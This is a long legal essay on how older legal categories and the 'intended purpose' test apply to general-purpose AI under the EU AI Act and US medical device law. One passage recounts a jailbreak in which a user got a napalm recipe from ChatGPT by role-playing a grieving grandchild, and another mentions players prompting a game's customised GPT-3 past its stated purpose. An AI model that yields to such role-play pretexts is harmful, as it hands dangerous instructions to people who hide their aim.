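# How inherited legal categories misfit general-purpose AI models

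## How AI rules borrow older legal definitions

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. To decide which rules apply to such a model, legislators in the European Union and the United States have relied heavily on existing categories: the medical device, critical infrastructure, the national security system and the online search engine. Earlier drafters wrote those categories for things with a single purpose, operator or place of use, but a general-purpose model has many of each.

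The same AI model may fall into different legal categories depending on how it is used. Suppose a patient asks a model, through a health app, whether a mole looks dangerous. An engineer at an electricity company asks the same model which lines to switch off before a storm, and an analyst at an intelligence agency has it summarise reports. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that produce its answers, are identical in all three cases. The health app may be a medical device, depending largely on what its maker says it is for. The engineer's assistant may be a safety component of critical infrastructure, which would put it under the heaviest ordinary duties of the EU's AI Act. The analyst's tool falls outside the AI Act if it serves only national security, and in the United States it may be part of a national security system, with its own rules and overseers.

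### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains both old categories and a new one. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable, the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside check before sale. Or its use may appear in Annex III, which includes biometric identification, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. General-purpose models have their own chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses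 in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The Official Journal dates that regulation 8 July 2026. The Parliament's note gives its adoption date as 29 May, which cannot be right, since Parliament took its position only on 16 June.

### Why legislators borrow

Established legal terms come with court rulings, official guidance and a profession that knows how to argue about them. Lawyers tend to favour such terms even apart from these advantages. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, calls this tendency "coherentist". A coherentist responds to a new technology by asking how existing legal doctrine applies to it. Brownsword contrasts this approach with bespoke legislation, such as the 1990 British statute that regulated in vitro fertilisation and embryo research. The AI Act is largely bespoke legislation, but it defines many of its boundaries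 using existing legal categories.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, borrows repeatedly from older EU texts. It uses a 2003 recommendation to define a small business and a 2011 criminal-law directive to define child sexual abuse material. It makes the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, the supervisor of AI systems inside very large online platforms, and it takes the list of those platforms from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. It also relies on existing institutions. Testing bodies that already check products under laws such as the medical device regulation may, for 18 months and under certain conditions, check high-risk AI in those products before they are appointed under the AI Act itself.

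*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of why technological change so often creates problems for law, gives general reasons for reusing older definitions. People find it easier to comply when few rules govern a kind of conduct, when the rules take little expertise to apply, and when few institutions make the decisions. A rule made by many people, as in a legislature, may also need compromise. Reusing a definition that 27 governments already apply leaves them less to negotiate.

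New definitions are also hard to write, and can seem less clear than established ones such as "medical device". *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) examines the definition that the EU's member governments proposed in 2022, which depended on whether the provider intended the system to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation or pattern detection. The paper finds this loose enough that it might cover linear regression, the textbook method of fitting a line to data. In a survey it cites, 45% of EU start-ups said that their systems met the draft definition and another 13% were not sure.

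### What comes with a borrowed definition

Older legal definitions are a reliable basis for AI rules on medical devices, at least. But laws rest on some unwritten factual assumptions, and Friedman (2001) points out in *Does Technology Require New Law?* that technology can change those facts until a legal category is obsolete or even meaningless. Bennett Moses gives the example of the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to the "mother" didn't need to define the word, except in cases of adoption. Once one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child, "mother" could mean either of them.

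The roles covered by the term "manufacturer" have separated in much the same way. The maker of a heart monitor typically designs it, knows what is inside it, decides what it is for and sells it. With a product built on a general-purpose model, three or four companies may share those roles.

A rule's wording can also stop matching its purpose. Suppose the rule "no vehicles in the park", a common example in law teaching, exists to keep the park quiet. Bennett Moses discusses imaginary "bubble cars", which the rule bans needlessly because they make no noise and bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, and "hover cars", which the rule may miss because they make plenty of noise above the park without driving through it. Similarly, when a legislator copies a definition into a new statute, the original reason for its wording may not carry over.

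Scholars call the general problem regulatory disconnection. Brownsword (2019), in *The Regulation of New Technologies in Professional Service Sectors*, describes a dilemma behind it: the more accurately legislators describe the current state of a technology, the sooner the description goes out of date. They can write vaguer standards or leave the updating to an agency, but Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Regulatory connection II*, see a lasting tension between the flexibility that keeps a rule current and the predictability people need to comply. A borrowed definition presents a slightly different problem because it described something other than AI models from the start.

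Bennett Moses distinguishes uncertainty that a thoughtful drafter could have reduced from uncertainty that nobody could have prevented, because the world later changed in a way no one foresaw. The drafters of the EU's medical device regulation have that second excuse, since it dates from 2017, years before ChatGPT. The AI Act's drafters don't have this excuse because they knew about general-purpose models and wrote a chapter for them, yet kept the old categories for much of the rest of the Act.

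Still, older legal categories usually fit AI models. Bennett Moses retells the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's story mocking a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. General law applies to churns, just as fraud law applies to fraud committed with a chatbot. Anyone who says that an old category misfits a model therefore has to produce a case in which the old test gives a wrong answer or conflicting answers.

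### Five kinds of test

The borrowed categories rest on five kinds of test. Each works well for a particular sort of thing.

| Test | Example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment | The maker knows the use in advance, and buyers mostly keep to it |
| Function within a system | A part is a safety component if it guards against danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property | The part has a fixed place in one larger thing, so an engineer can trace what its failure would do |
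| Formal designation of the operator | An electricity company is a "critical entity" once an EU member state has identified it as one | The operator controls the equipment on which its service depends |
| Exclusive use | A system is outside the AI Act if it serves only military, defence or national security purposes | Each item has one kind of user, or each user has a separate item |
| Number of users | The EU's strictest platform rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU | The service has clear edges, and somebody can count the people inside them |

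In practice, legislators combine different kinds of legal test. A platform must pass the user threshold and also receive a designation from the Commission. The definition of a safety component now combines function with purpose. Under the European Union's omnibus, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. The omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance, but still covers any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

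One half of the definition of a safety component depends on the vendor's description of the product, and the other half depends on consequences the vendor may know nothing about. The two halves agree for an ordinary circuit breaker, but they can disagree for a general-purpose assistant. If the vendor sells the assistant as an office tool for drafting and summarising, it has no safety function, because the vendor never gave it one. It may still be a safety component if a control room has come to rely on it and a wrong answer could black out a hospital.

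### From model to use

Different parties control the steps between a trained model and the patient or power line it affects. The model's developer chooses the training data, trains the model and holds the weights. Someone then turns the model into a system, meaning a usable product such as a chatbot, by adding an interface, standing instructions and filters. A company usually states what the system is for at this stage. A manufacturer may put the system into a larger product, such as a scanner or a machine tool, and take that product through its safety checks. Finally, an organisation, which the AI Act calls the "deployer", uses the system under its own authority, and its staff or customers type what they like.

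The AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A developer that sells its own chatbot is therefore the provider of both the model and the system. A developer that only publishes its model's weights for anyone to download is the provider of the model alone, and it cannot recall the copies.

The makers of an AI system have less control over how people use it than statutes tend to presume. Uuk and colleagues describe *AI Dungeon*, a video game whose makers had customised the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that the right prompts gave them access to the rest of GPT-3's abilities, so they could use a system with one stated purpose as a general-purpose model.

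The split also determines who supervises a system. Under the omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises it if one provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. If an unrelated company builds the same sort of system on that model, a national authority normally supervises it. Regulated products and critical infrastructure are exceptions to the common-ownership rule. National authorities would therefore still supervise the health app if it is a medical device, and the grid assistant if it is a safety component, even if the model's developer had built them.

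### Four ways a category can misfit

A rule leaves a gap when a use carries the risk the rule was meant to address but falls outside its definition. Bennett Moses gives the example of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which protected people whose impairment "limits" a major life activity. The Supreme Court read the present tense strictly, so as the law stood in 2007, an employee dismissed over a gene for a future illness might have had no remedy, although the dismissal would have been about as unfair as one over an existing impairment. The drafters had existing impairments in mind, but their choice of tense also determined how the Act applied to genetic test results.

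The opposite problem is double coverage, where the same model or use falls under two regimes whose duties overlap or conflict. This happened to lift operators, who were arguably both occupiers of premises and common carriers, and it has happened to AI in machinery. The European Union's omnibus acknowledges that the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation might overlap, and it takes most of the AI Act's direct requirements off machinery. Because this could have left a gap, the omnibus also requires the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, both the AI Act and the relevant product law still apply. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit AI Act duties because the product law already gives equal protection.

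A model's legal status can also change when the model itself does not. This can happen when a vendor rewrites a sales page, a government designates a customer as critical, or a service gains its 45-millionth user. If a model's developer buys a start-up that built a product on it, supervision of that product may pass from a national authority to the AI Office. It is reasonable for rules to depend on circumstances, just as a lorry comes under different rules when it carries explosives instead of flour. But problems arise when the new duties concern choices made long before, such as what data to train on.

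The fourth misfit is a duty that falls on a party unable to perform it. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that use trained models to work from data sets that meet quality criteria, but a company that rents access to a model has probably never seen the training data. The Act obliges suppliers to pass on necessary information, and the omnibus has added fines for those that fail to, which should help a company that has a supplier. These rules do less for suppliers themselves. A developer that has published its weights cannot monitor a copy running in a stranger's control room, even if the law requires it to.

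## Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies most AI systems by their intended purpose, which is roughly what the provider says they are for. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. A chatbot sold as a general-purpose assistant can also rank applicants, though its maker may never have mentioned that use. The European Commission proposed how to handle this case in draft guidelines in May 2026, but business groups dislike the proposal.

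### A concept from product safety law

EU law regulates many products by use, because the same material can need different tests for different uses. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers lay in the ground to drain or reinforce it. A manufacturer has to follow one European standard when it sells the fabric for roads and another when it sells it for dams. This works because the manufacturer knows before the sale how the fabric will need to perform in a dam.

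A product's quality is also judged against its purpose. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres taller than advertised. Most buyers would not have cared, but the seller had sold this pony for competitions, and it was too tall to enter them. The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, similarly defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer claims for it.

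The AI Act took over both functions. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions for use, promotional or sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The list doesn't include how customers use the system or what the system can do. Because advertising counts, a provider can't describe its product more modestly to regulators than to customers.

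Once a system is classified as high-risk, its intended purpose also affects what the provider has to do. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick examined, the purpose determined which tests were suitable, what level of accuracy was appropriate and how long the provider had to keep logs. Testing did not need to go beyond what the purpose required. They suggest that for a program that sorts CVs, checking for bias against protected groups might be enough.

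Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have foreseen. A provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when managing risks, but the possibility of misuse does not make a system high-risk.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, had no category for general-purpose AI. It followed a February 2020 White Paper in which the Commission planned to judge an AI application by its sector and intended use. Boine and Rolnick trace the White Paper's picture of AI to the controversies of the preceding years, especially the one over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. COMPAS used about half a dozen variables and had a single, clear purpose. OpenAI released GPT-3, which had no particular purpose, ten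 months before the proposal. Boine and Rolnick call the Commission's decision to keep its approach anyway an example of path dependence, in which earlier choices constrain later ones.

The EU's member governments, which negotiate in the Council, then changed their minds about who should be responsible:

- In November 2021 a Council draft stated that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore trigger no duties under the Act. Anyone who went on to use it for a high-risk purpose would count as its provider.
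- In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed this. Providers of general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have most of the high-risk duties, unless they had explicitly excluded all such uses in the instructions or accompanying information.
- In November 2022 the Council settled on a compromise. Some of the high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted on how and had written a further legal act.

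OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the European Parliament had adopted its version of the AI Act. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a version that added duties for developers of foundation models, its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. These developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, vet their data and write documentation for the companies building on their models.

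The European Parliament lists the final Act's chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that it and the Council made to the proposal. But the definition of intended purpose hardly changed. The version Boine and Rolnick quote from the drafts matches Article 3(12) almost word for word. A chatbot is a system, so its provider still has to apply the purpose test to it, whatever separate duties the developer of the underlying model has.

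### Boine and Rolnick's argument

Boine and Rolnick argue that a system without an intended purpose does not fit the Act's high-risk duties, because those duties assume that the purpose is set before the system is built. A developer of exam-grading software, for example, knows from the start that the software will judge pupils' essays, so the developer can collect suitable essays, test the software on them and fix the errors. The duties follow the same sequence. Providers must reduce risks through design, reach a level of accuracy that suits the purpose, and use data with the right statistical properties for the people the system will affect.

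The developer of a general-purpose model has done most of this work before anyone considers using the model for exams. According to Boine and Rolnick, the developer doesn't know during development whether a high-risk use will follow, and it can't comply in advance because the requirements depend on the exact use and population. A geotextile maker can adapt its fabric to roads or dams, but a model developer would need different data and methods for each application. That would defeat the purpose of having one model, and there are too many applications to prepare for. They mention researchers who got a language model to reproduce COMPAS's recidivism scores. The model wasn't built to predict reoffending, which is on the Commission's original list of high-risk uses.

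This argument is partly weaker than it was in 2023, when a developer could plausibly say that it did not know how its model would be used. The law firm DLA Piper observes in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that many providers now advertise their chatbots for recruitment, legal research and decisions in the public sector. Those providers can hardly be surprised by such uses. The number of possible uses also matters less than Boine and Rolnick suggest, because a provider only has to consider the ones that the Act treats as high-risk, and Annex III lists a finite number of them.

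The design part of the argument has held up better. A company can test a finished chatbot on job applications, fine-tune it, give it standing instructions and have a person check the results, but it can no longer choose the original training data to suit a particular hospital's applicants.

Boine and Rolnick also doubt that context is a reliable guide to harm. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot made up. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research the law, but a lawyer is not a judicial authority. Under the purpose test, a judge's research tool is therefore high-risk and a lawyer's is not, although a case invented by either may reach the same courtroom.

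### The draft guidelines, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline of 2 February. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, nevertheless expect them to influence how regulators classify systems. The draft's general principles deal with intended purpose in five paragraphs.

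Paragraph 10 repeats the definition in Article 3(12) and distinguishes intended use from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which it defines as use outside the intended purpose.

In paragraph 11, the Commission tells providers to describe what their systems do and are for, "leaving no ambiguity". If a system is meant for several contexts, the provider should describe those contexts so that a reader can tell whether any would make the system high-risk.

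Paragraph 12 applies this to systems with many purposes. The Commission looks at how a provider presents its system in the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not mention contracts, terms of service or usage policies. If the materials present the system as broadly applicable and "do not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include such uses, and the system will be high-risk. The Commission says this holds in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

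The same paragraph closes a loophole that the French presidency's text had left open in 2022. Boine and Rolnick had expected providers simply to exclude high-risk uses in their terms of use. Under the draft, stating an exclusion is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promote the excluded use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials.

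Under paragraph 13, the provider makes the first assessment, supervised by the national market surveillance authorities. Paragraph 14 warns that distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties can take on a provider's duties under Article 25, for instance by changing a system's intended purpose.

### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

Paragraphs 10 and 12 treat foreseeable uses differently. Suppose a provider advertises a chatbot for "any task at work", and a recruiter uses it to rank applicants, as anyone could have foreseen. Under paragraph 10, a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is misuse, which doesn't count towards classification. Under paragraph 12, foreseeability is a reason to treat a use as part of the intended purpose. If foreseeability alone were enough, every foreseeable use would be an intended use, and none could be misuse under paragraph 10.

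The two paragraphs can be reconciled by taking the steps in order. A regulator first looks at how broadly the provider presents the system. The regulator then asks which high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable only if the presentation is broad and nothing consistently limits it. Ranking applicants is a task at work, so the provider's own words already cover it. By contrast, a company that sells an assistant for writing spreadsheet formulas has described a narrow product. Pasting in a stack of CVs would be misuse of that product, even though the company may well foresee it.

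This reading leaves two problems. First, the Commission's draft says that broad systems count as high-risk "in particular" where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. That wording makes foreseeability the clearest case rather than a condition, and the draft doesn't say what else would suffice. Second, Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has *specified*, with its specific context and conditions, and "any task at work" specifies very little. The Commission deems such a purpose to include high-risk uses, but a provider could argue in court that failing to exclude a use is not the same as specifying it.

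Other parts of the Act offer some support to both sides. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, written before the draft guidelines, points to the Act's rules on supervising general-purpose systems. Authorities must cooperate when they suspect that such a system breaks the rules and it can serve "at least one purpose that is classified as high-risk". A regulator might infer that legislators expected the high-risk rules to cover general-purpose systems that have high-risk uses. But a provider could reply that the legislators distinguished capability from intent, since that article refers to what a system *can* do and Annex III to what a provider *intends*. The drafting history slightly favours the Commission, because the Council once proposed to state outright that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, and the final Act has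 no such rule.

The Commission's position is strong where a provider's marketing shows a high-risk use, since Article 3(12) lists sales materials among the sources for determining intended purpose. It is weaker where the marketing is merely vague. DLA Piper thinks paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, which may be hard to rebut.

### A chatbot for recruiters

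A chatbot's terms of service might forbid customers to use it to rank job applicants, while its sales page shows a recruiter doing that under the slogan "Your five best candidates in a minute".

Ranking job applicants falls under Annex III, which covers the recruitment and selection of people. On DLA Piper's reading of the draft, tools that analyse, filter, score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk. The chatbot's terms exclude this use, but its sales page promotes it. Under paragraph 12, merely excluding a use doesn't help a provider that promotes it elsewhere, so ranking applicants is part of the chatbot's intended purpose.

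Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can avoid high-risk status if, for example, it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. But this exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring individuals on their suitability for a job looks very much like profiling. The chatbot is high-risk, and its provider will have the full set of duties, while the recruiter, as an ordinary deployer, has lighter ones.

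That was easy because the provider contradicted itself. Other combinations give different results:

| What the sales page shows | What the terms say | Likely result under the draft | Who has a provider's duties if a recruiter ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters ranking applicants | Ranking forbidden | High-risk | The chatbot's provider |
| "Any task at work" | Nothing about hiring | High-risk | The chatbot's provider |
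| "Any task at work" | One clause forbids ranking | Unclear | Each side can point to the other |
| Recruiters planning interviews | Ranking forbidden, and the manual agrees | Not high-risk on account of hiring | Probably the recruiter's employer |

A sales page may show recruiters using the product to plan interviews, because DLA Piper lists this among the ancillary tasks that can stay outside the high-risk category, along with structuring CV data and detecting duplicates. It is unclear how to classify a chatbot marketed for "any task at work" with a single clause against ranking candidates. The exclusion appears in only one document, so the Commission may not consider it consistent enough. But the marketing doesn't specifically promote hiring, so the Commission's warning about empty exclusions doesn't quite apply.

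CEE Legal Matters raises a harder case, in which OpenAI bans CV screening on ChatGPT for everyone except a few valuable clients. Would all of ChatGPT become high-risk, or only the service those clients receive? One could argue that the clients have a different system because its intended purpose differs, even though the software is the same. Putting every other customer under the high-risk rules would seem disproportionate. Paragraph 12 does not settle the question, although the requirement for coherence across all materials suggests that the provider would at least need separate documents for the two groups.

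### Does this make nearly every chatbot high-risk?

When the consultation closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups were concerned the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Abel Dantas sets out the large model providers' argument as he understands it. People can use a general-purpose model for anything, so if the mere ability to do a high-risk task were enough, almost every general-purpose system would be high-risk and the separate general-purpose category would collapse.

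Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, an expert body advising the Commission, considers this a straw man. The draft makes a system high-risk if the provider presents it as able to do anything and does not seriously limit its high-risk uses, not simply because the system is capable. Dantas sees three honest choices for a provider: comply with the rules for the high-risk uses, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that actually blocks those uses. Developers already train their models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so in Dantas's view they cannot claim to be unable to constrain the models.

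Dantas is right about the text. Article 25 also supports the idea that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk, because it covers cases where someone changes the purpose of a general-purpose system that was not previously high-risk. If industry's fears come true, this provision would have very little left to apply to, which would be awkward for the Commission.

The comparison with bomb-making is less convincing. Users can sometimes get around refusals. Boine and Rolnick recount how one user obtained a napalm recipe from ChatGPT by pretending to miss a late grandmother who used to recite it at bedtime. Hiring requests are also harder to block than requests about explosives, because ranking applicants looks like ordinary office work. A filter strict enough to stop a recruiter from comparing five CVs against a list of criteria might also stop a purchasing manager from comparing five suppliers.

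On the other hand, paragraph 12 may require less than Dantas implies. The Commission asks for limits that are clear and coherent in the provider's materials, and doesn't mention filters or refusals. A provider could remove mentions of recruiters from its sales page, repeat the exclusion in the manual and leave the chatbot unchanged. If that is enough, most chatbots could formally leave the high-risk category while recruiters go on using them, which is nearly the opposite of what business groups fear.

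Providers would lose sales from this, because they would have to stop advertising to employers, schools, lenders and public offices. Some have already accepted part of that loss. According to CEE Legal Matters, some providers were adding bans on high-risk uses to their licences before the draft appeared, and the more advanced business customers had begun to examine usage policies during negotiations. One of the lawyers it interviewed could imagine providers advertising their products partly on how broad or narrow the intended uses are.

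### When a customer becomes the provider

If a provider has excluded a high-risk use properly, the responsibility doesn't vanish. Article 25 can move it to the customer. Paragraph 14 of the European Commission's draft describes the three situations in which this happens:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. (A contract may allocate the duties differently.)
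- A company substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- A company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that ranks applicants with a chatbot sold for other work would fall under the last of these. DLA Piper goes further and says that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers only to the provider. A better reading is that the employer becomes a provider by changing the purpose, and that its own purpose is the intended purpose from then on.

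The employer's new duties were designed for a company that had built the system. The employer now needs a risk management system, technical documentation, data governance, testing and a conformity assessment. According to Boine and Rolnick, a user in this position would lack the access to training data it needs to check whether the data represent the people it wants to assess, and the information about the model it needs to write the technical documentation. They add that in most cases it would also have to fine-tune the model to reach the required accuracy. Many users of high-risk systems, they note, are schools, courts and emergency services, which are unlikely to have the money or staff for this. They expect some users not to comply, and think others may avoid general-purpose systems for high-risk work.

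Article 25(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one, hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access. But this doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear exclusion, which the Commission asks for in paragraph 12, can therefore keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category and also free the provider from having to give documents to a customer who breaks the terms. The employer then has all the duties but little of the information it needs to perform them.

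Assigning these duties to the employer seems fair if it knew what it was doing, because it ignored a warning and a provider should not have to prepare paperwork for uses it has forbidden. The rule is harder to justify to the applicants, who gain nothing from duties the employer cannot carry out.

Article 25(4) separately covers companies that supply systems, tools, services or components to the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes it as part of the Act's general rules for cooperation, but cautions that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act. An employer that has accidentally become a provider might still try to use Article 25(4) to get the documents it needs. It is unclear whether that would work against a supplier that had banned the use.

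Employers may also become providers without knowing it. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters, calls the provisions a "massive time bomb". The article gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft bans the use of its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but an employee at a customer company uses it for that anyway. A rejected applicant then requests their personal data under EU data protection law and discovers how the company made its choice. The company could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to meet duties that its management did not know about.

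The employee's use of Copilot to screen CVs might not change its intended purpose. The use falls outside that purpose but is foreseeable, which fits the Act's description of misuse. If a single episode of misuse also changed the intended purpose, the two concepts would merge again, this time to the customer's disadvantage. It might be better to say that a company changes the purpose only when it adopts the new use as its own, for example by telling its recruiters to screen CVs that way or by letting a known practice continue. Neither the definition nor the draft guidelines make this distinction.

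### Where the guidelines stand

The Commission has promised guidance that could draw this line. In December 2025 it said that guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain would follow in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). A footnote to paragraph 14 of the May draft confirms that the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will explain the three situations in more detail. It has also planned guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to a list reprinted in European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

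The consultation on the classification guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. A week later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as a draft, although the Commission had adopted its final guidelines on transparency on 20 July. Neither the final classification guidelines nor the guidelines on Article 25 appear to have been published by early December. The Advisory Forum and the AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, both met in November, but the accounts of their meetings in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mention neither document. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, which leaves the Commission about a year to publish both documents before providers, including customers who have become providers, must comply.

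## Medical devices in US law

US law, like EU law, classifies a product as a medical device based on its intended purpose, but it accepts more kinds of evidence of that purpose. EU regulators look at the provider's own materials, while US regulators can also consider the product's design and how people use it with the maker's knowledge. In principle, US regulators could therefore find that a company intends its chatbot to diagnose disease even if the company has never said so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has made little use of this power. It regards the models underlying chatbots as generally outside the device definition and focuses on the products that companies build with them.

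Only some of the texts in this area are law. Congress wrote the device definition and the exclusions for software, and the FDA's regulation on intended use also has legal force. The FDA's guidance explains how the agency reads the law and which products it will leave alone, but it binds neither companies nor courts. The FDA's 2024 and 2026 papers on generative AI have even less weight, because the agency wrote them only to prompt discussion.

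### The definition and the evidence of intent

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, an instrument, machine, implant or similar article is a device if it is intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition also covers components and accessories. An article that works mainly through chemical action or metabolism is usually a drug instead.

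A regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, settles whose intention counts. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for an advisory committee, summarises it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. The FDA can prove that intent from:

- what they say, including labels, advertising and spoken or written statements
- the design or composition of the product
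- the circumstances of its distribution, which can include the fact that people use it, with the maker's knowledge, for something the maker neither labels nor advertises it for.

Since 2021, if the FDA has already authorised a device for one use, the regulation has not treated the maker as intending a new use merely because it knows that health care providers have adopted one. The maker of a general chatbot can't directly rely on this protection, because the FDA has never authorised the chatbot for any use.

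Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a mole to a general chatbot and asks whether it is cancer. The company has made no health claims, but it knows that many users ask such questions and has trained the model to answer them well. Under 801.4, that knowledge and training are both evidence of intent, but it is uncertain whether they would be enough without a health claim. A company may improve its model's medical answers because it wants a diagnostic tool, or because it expects people to ask and doesn't want the answers to hurt them.

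### The software Congress excluded

Congress narrowed the device definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o) to the older statute. The section excludes certain software functions, including administrative support for a health care facility, electronic patient records, the storage and display of test results, and encouragement of a healthy lifestyle when this is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives scheduling and billing as examples of administrative AI that the FDA does not typically regulate.

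The exclusion that matters most here covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient. According to the American Hospital Association, or AHA, Congress wanted to keep the FDA away from low-risk software of this kind while leaving it in charge of software that replaces a professional's judgment. Section 520(o)(1)(E) sets four conditions, and a function must meet all of them:

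1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It is meant to support a health care professional, or give that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
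4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A general-purpose model can meet the first condition and fail it within one conversation. It analyses text when a doctor types a description of a rash, but it analyses what is arguably a medical image when the doctor uploads a photograph of the same rash to get a diagnosis. The third condition excludes advice to patients, so advice that would be exempt when a company offers it to doctors loses the exemption when the company offers it to the public, even if the words are the same.

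The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a language model. A conventional program can display the guideline it followed and the patient data it used. A language model can also list reasons and cite guidelines, but its stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. A doctor with enough time and expertise can still check the recommendation against the cited guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. This is harder when the recommendation is based on forty pages of notes, because the doctor would have to reread them all to notice an omission.

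Section 520(o) applies to each function separately. If one function of a product is a device and another is excluded, the FDA may not regulate the excluded one as a device, though it may assess how that function affects the safety of the other. This suits a general-purpose product better than an all-or-nothing rule would. But it depends on someone being able to list the functions, which is difficult when users create them by typing prompts. Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate some excluded functions as devices, including decision support, if it finds that they are reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health.

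### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA reissued its guidance on decision support and on general wellness products in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies two considerations in the decision-support guidance: whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, and whether the professional can check the basis of its advice.

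The new version of the guidance is more lenient about software that makes a single recommendation. In the 2022 version, the FDA placed software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment outside the exclusion because it considered such software to be directing the doctor. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Because this is enforcement discretion, the product may still legally be a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without Congress. The FDA still considers software for urgent decisions to be outside the exclusion, since a doctor treating a stroke, for example, has no time to review the software's reasoning.

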